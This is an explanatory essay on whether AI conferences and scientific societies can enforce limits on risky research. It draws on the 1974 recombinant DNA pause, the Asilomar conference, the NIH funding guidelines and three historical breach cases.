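# Can scientific societies and conferences govern risky AI research from within?

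## What scientific societies and conferences are, and what power they could have

Self-governance in science means that researchers set limits on one another's work and apply them through bodies they run themselves, chiefly scientific societies, journals and conferences. In the best-known example, a group of biologists called in 1974 for a pause on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Artificial intelligence (AI) also has societies and conferences, and some of them have written rules about harmful research. How far those rules can restrain anyone depends on what the societies and conferences can grant or withhold, and on whether they can enforce penalties.

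### Societies, journals and conferences

A scientific society is an organization whose members are researchers in a field. It may run journals and conferences, give awards and issue a code of ethics; the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) does all of this for computing. Members often choose at least part of the leadership. For example, members of the Psychometric Society directly elect six of its twelve trustees for three-year terms, according to the society's *Board of Trustees* page.

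Journals and conferences, both called "venues", select papers by peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a paper and advise whether to publish it. Journal articles carry the most weight in most sciences, but in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, conference papers carry much of that weight. Three of the largest machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Journals in the field take submissions on "a rolling schedule outside of the conference cycle" (NeurIPS, 2026). A conference sets one deadline, decides on all submissions in a single round and then brings the authors together for a few days. ICML (2026) counted 24,661 submissions, 6,552 accepted papers and 20,456 in-person attendees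 as its meeting opened in Seoul.

Volunteers run these conferences, and most of them change roles or leave each year. Program chairs are the researchers who manage a conference's paper selection for one year and make the final decisions. For 2026, the NeurIPS board appointed a senior program chair, who then assembled the rest of the program chair team (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS had four program chairs in 2024 and four different ones in 2025, according to its *Organizing Committee* pages for those years. Some experience carries over. Razvan Pascanu of Google DeepMind, for example, was a program chair in 2025 and a general chair in 2026.

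The NeurIPS board stays in place longer than the conference chairs, who change each year. *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026) lists fifteen officers and members, seven of whom work for Apple, Google, Microsoft or Meta. A strict rule on risky research could therefore apply to the employers of nearly half the board. These ties matter because the board would have to back any penalty, though they are not evidence that anyone has bent a rule.

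### From submission to decision

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers describes how the conference decides which papers to accept. Authors upload a paper of up to nine pages without their names on it, together with a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. The organisers can reject a paper for breaking a rule, whatever its scientific merit, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise, reviewers score it from 1 to 6. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, summarises the reviews, the authors reply, and the reviewers and area chair discuss the paper. The area chair then proposes a decision, a senior area chair checks it against others in the same subject, and the program chairs make the final decision.

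Along the way a reviewer can attach an ethics flag, which sends the paper to separate ethics reviewers. They comment but cannot reject.

Conferences handle so many submissions that they have little time for any one paper. ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, about four per reviewer, and accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of valid submissions. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Five people, the senior program chair and four program chairs, were responsible for all the 2025 submissions. They checked many of the papers whose outcome did not match their scores, but did not have time to check them all.

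Organisers have begun to limit how many papers each author may submit. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that the limit will be 20 at ICLR in 2027 and 25 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Any new rule that needs an expert to read papers closely for danger will compete for the same scarce reviewing time.

Peer review also gives conferences limited control over what the public sees, because authors can post a paper without review as a preprint, for example on the arXiv server. NeurIPS does not reject papers for having been posted this way, so when a reviewer worries about a method, the paper may already have been online for weeks. Authors may also withdraw a submission at any point.

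### What counts as risky AI research

Risky AI research here means work whose results could plausibly contribute to serious harm outside the laboratory. The term "dual-use research" covers any research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. That includes much of machine learning, so the term is too broad to identify the work a society might want to restrain.

If a team releases a model that designs drug molecules, along with its training data, someone else can use the same model to search for poisons. The danger in this case lies in something people can copy, and a venue can at least ask how the team plans to release it. The NeurIPS code of ethics, for example, calls for safeguards, such as conditions of access, on models with a high risk of misuse.

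A team might also publish a method for using AI to find security flaws in widely used software. Defenders can repair the flaws and attackers can exploit them, so it matters a great deal who learns about them first. Under the same code, authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's procedure for responsible disclosure, which normally means warning the owner privately before publishing.

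The hardest case for a venue is a technique that halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. No one can identify a particular victim, but every developer who reads the paper can build more capable AI sooner, including developers with poor safeguards. The NeurIPS code lists eight areas of particular concern, including safety, surveillance and the environment, but not the pace of AI progress. To slow such work, a conference would have to penalise the kind of advance it now exists to reward. The NeurIPS review form reserves its top score for papers with "groundbreaking impact on one or more areas of AI", provided that they leave no ethical question unaddressed.

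### Governing from within

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, borrow the phrase "governance from within" from a 2006 article by Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham. They use it for measures that come from a scientific community's own concern for society and that the community itself puts into effect. Examples include a scientific society's code of ethics, a conference's rule on harmful papers, and a pause that researchers agree among themselves. The term excludes government regulation, even if scientists drafted it.

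Three other parties control research, and they hold different levers.

| Who controls | What they can withhold or impose | When they usually act | Whom they can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers, through societies and venues | Publication, membership, standing | After the work, at submission or on a complaint | Members, authors, reviewers, attendees |
| Funders | Money | Before the work, at the grant application | Researchers who want the grant |
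| Employers | Jobs, equipment, permission to start or to publish | Before and during the work | Their staff and students |
| States | Laws, licences, fines, prosecution | At any stage | Anyone within their jurisdiction |

Prunkl and colleagues compare conference rules with institutional review boards, the committees that must usually approve research on human subjects before it begins. Timing may be the most important difference. A conference receives a paper only after the project is over, so it cannot stop an experiment as a review board can. If it objects to a dangerous model, the model already exists and its makers can keep using it.

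A single researcher may answer to all four parties at once, and the venue also answers to the state. In 2026, for example, the NeurIPS handbook linked to a US government sanctions tool that covered more restrictions than the law required the conference to follow. The organisers apologised on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page and corrected the link, but they still had to comply with the narrower, mandatory set.

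### What a society or venue can grant or refuse

Publication is the most obvious good a venue can withhold. A venue can decline a paper, and NeurIPS also reserves the right to revoke a paper's published status after the conference if its authors broke the code. Researchers value acceptance because it is scarce and because the people who hire and promote them look for it.

Membership and standing are controlled mainly by societies. As of August 2022, ACM's enforcement procedures included a letter of admonishment, counselling, a bar on volunteering or attending conferences, a ban on publishing in some or all ACM publications, suspension and expulsion. In SIGCHI, ACM's group for human-computer interaction, offenders can also lose an advanced grade of membership and eligibility for awards, in some cases for life. Venues can damage reputations too. NeurIPS may report offenders to their home institutions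 and share their names with sister conferences.

Conferences are also where people find collaborators and jobs. NeurIPS runs a careers site and sells exhibition space, so a student who is excluded loses chances to meet collaborators and employers as well as the chance to present a poster. Organisers can also use access to the meeting as a reward. In 2026 ICML gave free registration to the top quarter of its reviewers, while warning that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers desk rejected.

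These goods matter much more to some people than to others. A doctoral student may need two or three accepted papers to get a first job. An engineer at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) may have a salary, colleagues and computing power without relying on conferences, and may work on systems the company never plans to publish anything about.

### Enforcement capacity

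A power to refuse things becomes a power to govern only if the body can use it against someone who breaks a rule. Enforcement capacity is the ability to do that, and it has four conditions:

1. **Detection.** The body can find out that someone has broken the rule.
2. **Reach.** The person responsible is subject to the body's decisions, for instance as a member, author, reviewer or attendee.
3. **Cost.** The body can impose a loss large enough to matter to that person's choices.
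4. **Staying power.** The body holds to the penalty when the person, an employer, a sponsor or a lawyer pushes back.

A rule has enforcement capacity only when all four conditions hold for the same breach. Strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a lifetime ban is no threat to someone whose breach nobody can discover.

Breaches are easiest to detect when the evidence is in the paper. ICLR could use software to search every submission for references to publications that do not exist, then have people check the results. A program chair has no comparable way to learn how a company tested a model before releasing it. ACM depends largely on complaints. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reported in 2023 that ACM received five to ten complaints a year under its code of ethics, of which two to five were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate.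 That is a small number for a worldwide profession, though these figures do not measure how many breaches went unreported.

ACM's complaint procedure covers its members, including members of its special interest groups, and a conference's rules bind those who take part. People who neither join a society nor submit to a conference are not bound by the rules of either.

It is harder to tell in advance whether a society would keep enforcing its rules under pressure, but written procedures suggest some of the difficulties. A contested ACM case that went to the full governing Council needed the votes of three-fourths of all Council members. When ACM considered telling more people about serious violations, a law firm advised that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant". Prunkl and colleagues also warn that ethical oversight by peers weakens where the community has not agreed on its norms.

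Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that penalties matter. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a programme in which American chemical companies pledged to improve their environmental conduct. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform. Part of the reason, according to Lenox (2004) in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, is that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a single firm can leave the effort to others. Researchers may care more than chemical companies about what their colleagues think of them, but an AI laboratory that cuts corners also damages public trust in its whole field.

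The penalty need not come from the body alone. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, describes effective programmes as drawing on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, often with third parties checking compliance. People also follow rules that nobody could enforce when they agree with them, so the four conditions concern what happens when a researcher disagrees.

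A hypothetical case shows how a rule can come close to working and still fail. A conference requires any paper on a new way to find software flaws to include proof that the authors warned the software's owners ninety days earlier. Authors who submit without proof have their paper rejected and may not submit again for two years. Eight researchers at a large technology company submit a paper without it. The conference can easily detect the violation because the required field on the submission form is empty. It can penalize all eight researchers because their names are on the paper. The penalty would hurt most of them, because they are early in their careers and need conference papers to get their next job.

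The program chairs reject the paper and announce the ban. The company replies that it sponsors the conference and employs several hundred of its reviewers, and its lawyers ask to see the chairs' reasoning. With eleven days left to finish the programme, the chairs accept a promise to warn the owners soon, restore the paper and drop the ban. The rule has met the conditions of detection, reach and cost but failed on staying power, and next year's chairs will take over a rule that the whole field knows is negotiable.

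## The pause on recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 to 1975

The conference in that example had a penalty but dropped it under pressure. In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments. They set no penalty for refusing, yet no breach is known. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting that ended the pause "near-mythic", a precedent that people now treat as a model for scientists governing themselves. Whether it is a good model depends largely on why researchers complied.

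### What a moratorium is

A moratorium is a temporary halt to a specified kind of research until some condition is met. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan distinguishes a true moratorium, "a suspension of activity pending further analysis or other action", from "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

American policy on test-tube fertilisation shows the difference between a moratorium and a ban. Federal rules allowed the government to fund such research only after a national ethics board had reviewed it. In 1980 the board lost its budget and closed. Cook-Deegan counts the result as a ban, though people called it a moratorium, because nobody was doing any work that could end it. His classic example of a true moratorium is the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, when scientists held off while others worked out how to do them safely.

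### The experiment that raised the alarm

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973, researchers usually made it by cutting two DNA molecules with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, letting the ends pair up, and sealing the join with a second enzyme. They then put the product into a bacterium. If one of the pieces was a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, the bacterium also copied the foreign gene and passed it on when it divided.

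Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to copy the virus's genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might escape the laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread a cancer-causing gene.

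No one could say how likely any of those steps was. SV40 had already contaminated some early polio vaccine. The available information on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, but researchers thought a fuller search would be necessary, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. (Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main US funder of medical research, when it issued its 1976 guidelines on this work, and so was not a detached historian.)

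Berg saw no real danger at first, but he put off that part of the work after consulting colleagues. Mertz had already backed out because she did not want to create "a monster that killed a million people" (quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, 2025). The next year she helped discover that the enzyme EcoRI easily makes DNA ends that stick together. Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts that she used the enzyme to build the SV40 hybrid, then destroyed the molecules in a steriliser without ever putting them into bacteria.

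One laboratory's restraint could not stop the others, and Mertz's discovery had made the technique much easier. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to join two plasmids and got bacteria to copy the combined DNA.

### From a conference vote to a public request

Boyer described this work at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, June 11 to 15, 1973. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Soll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs set aside about half an hour on the last morning, and those who had not yet left voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. On their behalf, Singer and Soll (1973) warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They suggested that the Academy set up a study committee,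 but did not ask anyone to stop work. *Science* printed the letter that September.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. Before it met, John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog DNA in bacteria, which showed that the method could carry animal genes. Scientists were also telephoning Berg for materials. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that some of those asking for plasmids planned the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. When Berg asked callers about the risks, he found that they "really hadn't thought about it at all" (quoted in Distillations).

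Berg and six others met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on April 17, 1974, and agreed in a day to ask for a halt. Boyer, Cohen and two more colleagues later added their names. In the letter that appeared in *Science* on July 26, and also in *Nature*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

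- Type 1 was the construction of new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, when the strain did not already have it. It included plasmids that combined resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with that combination already existed in nature.
- Type 2 was the joining of any DNA from a tumour virus or other animal virus to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

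Researchers who wanted to join ordinary animal DNA to a plasmid, as in the frog experiment, only had to weigh their plans carefully. *Nature* dropped a word from the Type 1 definition, so Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, read it as banning research he had done for years. He wrote back at once that he wished the Americans had been less pompous.

The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading, but neither condition came with a clear test for when it had been met. In practice, the pause had an end because the signers also used the July 1974 letter to request an international meeting early in 1975 to review the evidence and discuss what to do. They also asked the NIH to set up a committee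 to study the hazards and write guidelines. These requests meant that people were working towards a decision from the start, as a true moratorium requires.

### Why researchers kept to the pause

Cook-Deegan reports no known violation of the voluntary pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", but nobody can know that, because nobody inspected laboratories, and a scientist who tried a deferred experiment and failed would have had nothing to publish and no reason to mention it.

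A success would have been much harder to hide, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it first. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to get that credit. The field was also small. The signers knew of "several groups" planning such work, and those groups depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory, for example, was a major source of the enzyme EcoRI.

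In the same field and the same years, familiarity alone was not enough to make some researchers keep a written agreement. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had worried since 1971 about sharing hybrid viruses that carried SV40 genes. The NIH came to require outside scientists to sign a memorandum on precautions before they received samples, but Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not follow it.

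The pause was easier to accept partly because it was short, with only seven months between the letter and the end of the conference. Cook-Deegan compares it to a motor race in which drivers hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, which they would accept far more readily than a permanent limit on their engines. Boyer and Cohen, who were ahead in the research, had signed the letter, so rivals who waited could reasonably expect them to wait too. The list of deferred experiments was also narrow enough that most molecular biologists could carry on with other work. The pause still disrupted some research. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped Type 1 experiments already under way, and David Baltimore, one of the signers, set aside polio studies that used the new technique.

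Researchers also had reason to fear for their own health. Around the time of an earlier meeting on tumour viruses, in January 1973, Berg had his laboratory's staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and Yi reports that all of them had been exposed. None was ill. But if a virus could get from the bench into everyone in the laboratory, altered bacteria might plausibly do the same. Cook-Deegan thinks researchers complied early on because they were genuinely concerned about the hazard, and that they soon also saw that a breach could lose them public trust.

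Reliance on a few funders probably helped the pause hold. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, according to the National Library of Medicine, and it also gave grants to some European laboratories. No funding rule yet enforced the pause, but anyone who openly ignored a committee of the National Academy would soon be applying to the same few agencies, where scientists from the same field judged the proposals.

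So the signers had a fair chance of detecting a successful breach, and they could reach most of the people able to commit one. An offender would have faced real but informal penalties. The signers' ability to sustain the pause was never tested, because they knew of no offender to punish and the pause ended before the temptation to break it grew much. Because the favourable circumstances were all present at once, it is impossible to say how many of them the pause needed.

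### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, from February 24 to 27, 1975. About 150 people came, though sources differ on the count. Fredrickson, who prints a list of names, gives roughly 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries. Berg decided whom to invite. Most of those invited were molecular biologists. A handful of lawyers, a few scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric, and sixteen reporters also attended. The reporters agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. The NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting.

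The list includes no elected officials, no one from a trade union or community group, and no one working in Africa, Latin America, China or India. Philippe Kourilsky, who came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". Mertz and Pollack, whose conversation in 1971 had started the affair, are also missing from the list.

Three working groups brought proposals on plasmids, animal viruses, and DNA from animals and other complex organisms. The plasmid group wanted a detailed scheme of restrictions. James Watson, who had signed the July letter, called for ending the pause without such restrictions, and Singer asked what had changed in six months. The virus group thought that existing rules for cancer viruses would be enough for most experiments. Only Lewis dissented, arguing that work with animal viruses should wait for safer carriers.

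Participants found a way forward in biological containment, an idea that Sydney Brenner of Cambridge pressed on the second day. Researchers would use bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. If that worked, nobody would need to know exactly how dangerous a particular gene was, since an escaped bacterium would die before it could spread. A group of specialists in bacterial viruses worked through the night and designed a safer carrier on paper by morning.

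The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Alexander Capron told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin described the lawsuits they might face and suggested that even the secretary of labor might have authority over their laboratories. "They put the fear of God into the audience," Berg recalled, according to Distillations. According to Fredrickson, the prospect of outside control made the participants more determined to reach their own agreement.

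The organisers drafted a statement overnight. On the last morning, Brenner called a vote on a sentence saying that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over", and it passed overwhelmingly. Participants argued over the details until the lunch bell. Berg then called for a show of hands on the whole statement, although Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. One participant counted about four hands against it. Fredrickson names five people who opposed it, including Cohen and Watson.

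*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the published statement, is based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It describes four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
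| Low | New kinds of organism that should be no more harmful or invasive than the original | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or disrupts an ecosystem | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened hosts and carriers |
| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and carriers |

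Most Type 2 experiments could now go ahead at the moderate level with weakened bacteria. Work stayed on hold if it involved copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, or growing more than ten litres of a culture that might make a harmful product. Little new evidence about the hazards had arrived since July. The participants ended the pause mainly because they believed they now had ways to stop the organisms from spreading, although some of the weakened strains did not yet exist.

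### What the organisers left off the agenda

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique in weapons. Yi reports that he excluded the first on the grounds that ethical and political questions could obscure the technical discussion of hazards. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who had taught Mertz at MIT. Signer proposed to talk about eugenics and about who controls the direction of research, and they did not invite him. Members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation and a longer pause, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

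Susan Wright, a historian of the period, argues that saving time was not the only reason to exclude military, industrial and medical uses from the meeting. In comments published in *spineless again*, a newsletter from the campaign group Biosafety Now, she says the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary controls, which made the exclusion essential. The July letter had already asked the NIH to write guidelines, which fits Wright's account but fits Baltimore's explanation just as well.

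The evidence on commerce is more awkward for the organisers. Cohen had reported the technique to Stanford's licensing office as an invention in June 1974, a month before his name appeared on the call for a pause. In November, with the pause in force, Stanford applied for a patent on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Morrow and another co-author refused to sign away their claims as inventors, and in January 1975 Morrow wrote to Berg about it. Two weeks before the conference, a Stanford official worried in a memo about how it looked to file for a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Berg feared that publicity would derail the safety discussions, and most participants attended without knowing about the application. When the other co-author asked Cohen about it at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it.

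The patent application did not break the pause, because it covered experiments already done. Cohen maintained that any income would go to the university, but that gave Stanford, Berg's employer, a financial interest in a technique whose safety rules Berg was helping to write.

Other critics focus on who was missing from the conference. In an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take account of public concerns around the world. The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to answer such complaints by changing who was invited. They brought together 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

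Berg later defended the original meeting, saying that the scientists' caution helped the technique to succeed and did much to calm the public. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" that Fredrickson described after the meeting. A better defence is that the participants barely managed to agree on containment in three and a half days, and would probably have left without any rules if eugenics and biological weapons had also been on the programme. That is a good reason for a short agenda, but it does not explain why the organisers failed to mention the patent, which would have taken very little time.

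## How funding rules replaced the pause

Like the pause before it, the Asilomar statement set no penalty for researchers who ignored it. On June 23, 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow to keep their funding. Scientists had drafted the rules, but a government agency could now enforce them.

### From a conference statement to a condition of funding

The NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, as the signers of the July letter had asked. The committee first met immediately after Asilomar and advised the NIH to use the conference's recommendations until it could write more detailed rules. An early draft drew many critical letters, most complaining that it was too lax. In December 1975 the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item.

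The chairman, DeWitt Stetten, telephoned the result to Fredrickson, the NIH director, who decided to hold a public hearing first. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that many people resented this decision. The hearing took place in February 1976, and the main changes that followed were administrative.

Environmental law called for an impact statement before the guidelines came out, and preparing one could take years. Fredrickson issued the guidelines first, partly because critics were threatening to obtain local bans and partly because the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He had reason to justify his decision, but if he was right, agreement among peers had begun to weaken within sixteen months of Asilomar.

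The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of laboratory, combined where necessary with weakened bacteria and plasmids. An NIH press release (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar statement. Some of these limits held without inspections because the required laboratories were so expensive. The NIH's draft impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), estimated that a small laboratory at the highest level would cost about $750,000. Fewer than thirty facilities in the country had the potential to meet that standard.

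For everything else, the NIH relied on paperwork and on people close to the work. The lead researcher on a grant had to supervise safety and report problems in writing. A biosafety committee at each institution oversaw the research, and the NIH required a signed Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement. Harvard Medical School formed its committee in December 1976. Sweetnam (1976), in *DNA for Love of Money*, reported that the school did so to keep its federal grants, which supplied more than half its budget.

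The NIH issued its rules on recombinant DNA research as guidelines rather than regulations, which carry more legal force. NIH director Donald Fredrickson preferred guidelines because the agency could revise them more easily. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes compliance to professional obligation and fear of losing NIH funding.

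The NIH also planned to ask the main scientific societies to endorse the guidelines, and to ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they had used. Each published paper would then have included a short account of how the work had complied.

At first the guidelines applied only to research that the NIH carried out or funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded, but the threat of losing a grant had no force against companies using their own money. The National Library of Medicine states that federal agencies used their regulatory powers to make private laboratories comply. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, describes most companies as complying voluntarily. Johnson's account is more likely, because in 1980 a senator was still proposing a law that would only have required unregulated laboratories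 to tell the government what they were doing.

### An uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

Researchers could put foreign genes only into carriers, called vectors, that the NIH had certified. In January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer, whose laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had built the plasmid, phoned the news home from Miami. A colleague told Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher racing several other groups to clone the insulin gene. Ullrich had been in the country for six months and, in Cook-Deegan's account, did not know that approval and certification were different. He started work with the plasmid, and Peter Seeburg, another researcher at the university, used it to clone the gene for growth hormone.

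On February 4 Ullrich learned at a meeting that the NIH had not certified pBR322. His group made no new clones after that, but kept growing and analysing its existing ones until at least March 3. By then Ullrich had confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene, the first gene anyone had cloned from a mammal.

William Rutter, who headed the department, telephoned Stetten, by then an NIH deputy director. Rutter later testified that they decided against a formal disclosure and agreed that the laboratory would destroy the clones. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. After the NIH certified a different plasmid in April, he used it to clone the gene again, and the university announced the success in May.

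The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard rumours that month through a technician, but the committee never got the full story. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently learned of the breach on September 9, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called with questions. Wade's article led to wide press coverage and a Senate hearing. The university and the NIH both investigated, and neither took further action.

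Much of what is known about the case comes from a later patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly. In 1995 a federal district court found that Ullrich had kept purified DNA from the banned experiments, and that the published data came from those experiments, not the repeat. It also found that commercial interests had driven the continued use of that material. Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory with Rutter, had written "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet" after a call to the biotechnology company Genentech.

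The university disputed the finding about the data. The district court held the patent unenforceable because of the deception. That would have been a heavy penalty, though it came eighteen years late. The Federal Circuit reversed the ruling in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997). It held that a reasonable patent examiner would not have considered compliance with the NIH guidelines important. It still found the disputed claims invalid, because the patent described only the rat gene but claimed the human one and others.

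### A missing agreement at Harvard

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had sat on the advisory committee that wrote the guidelines, but he openly criticized them. Takeshita's *Faculty, Students Advise NIH On New Gene Research Rules* quoted him calling them "excessively cautious". In late 1977 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom of information request that the NIH had no agreement on file for his recombinant DNA experiments.

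The NIH told the school in December that Thomas could not spend his $112,000 grant on the DNA research because he had missed a November 15 filing deadline. He could still use the money for other work (Dahl, 1977, *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*).

Investigators interviewed the laboratory's researchers, and none said that Thomas had broken the safety rules. The NIH found "no evidence" of non-compliant practice, Hays reported, and restored full use of the money after about five months. Thomas did admit that he "misspoke" when he told Harvard's biosafety committee that the NIH was holding up his grants until the committee approved his laboratory. In Cook-Deegan's reading, he was trying to speed up the approval. Cook-Deegan blames the NIH, Harvard and Thomas together for the missing agreement, and does not count the case as a real breach.

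### Martin Cline's patients abroad

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules. In May 1979 he asked the university's human subjects committee for permission to treat inherited blood diseases by adding a working gene to patients' cells. To avoid the recombinant DNA guidelines, he and his colleagues promised to cut up the DNA first so it would no longer count as recombinant. Four outside experts judged the experiment premature.

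UCLA's committee had still not decided in July 1980, when Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. Both had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. He exposed some of their cells to the gene, irradiated part of their bone marrow and returned the cells to their bodies. He used recombinant DNA after all, without telling either patient or getting the Israeli authorities' approval to use it. The committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Italy. Both patients lived for more than a decade, helped by other treatments.

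Rumours spread among blood researchers. One of these researchers, W. French Anderson of the NIH, was interested in gene therapy himself and mentioned the rumours to an NIH ethicist. The ethicist telephoned Cline, who denied everything. In September the NIH wrote to UCLA for an explanation, and in October the Los Angeles Times ran the story on its front page.

An NIH committee concluded in May 1981 that Cline had violated both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. The penalties appear in the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), the decision on his appeal. The NIH withheld $162,283, the next instalment of a grant for gene transfer in mice. It required advance approval of his future work with patients or recombinant DNA, and arranged for reviewers of his later applications to see the committee's report. Cline had also resigned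 as head of his department. (Cook-Deegan writes that several grants ended early, but the board's decision mentions only one, with conditions on the others.)

The NIH could penalize Cline even though he had gone abroad, because by 1980 its guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research sponsored by an institution that took NIH money, even if a particular experiment was funded from elsewhere. The board upheld the penalties, although one member of the institute's advisory council had thought the loss of the grant too harsh.

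### What the three cases had in common

| Condition | San Francisco | Harvard | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Slow. One senior official knew in March, but the responsible office heard from a reporter in September | Easy once an outside group asked to see the file | About three months, through rumours and then a newspaper |
| Reach | Yes, the NIH funded the work | Yes, through his grant | Yes, through UCLA's funding and his own |
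| Cost | Publicity and repeated work, but no lost grant | About five months without funds for recombinant DNA work | $162,283, restrictions on other grants and a damaged reputation |
| Staying power | Not shown, because the NIH imposed no penalty | The NIH kept the restriction until it had investigated | The penalties survived an appeal |

The NIH had authority in all three cases, but its own checks exposed none of them. It relied on reporters, campaigners and rival scientists to do so, some of whom had something to gain from speaking up.

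The penalties also bore little relation to what people had done. Thomas lost access to funding over a missing document, while the San Francisco group kept its funding after working for a month with clones it knew it should not have made. Later tests showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, so the San Francisco work had posed no extra danger, but nobody had that evidence when the experiments began.

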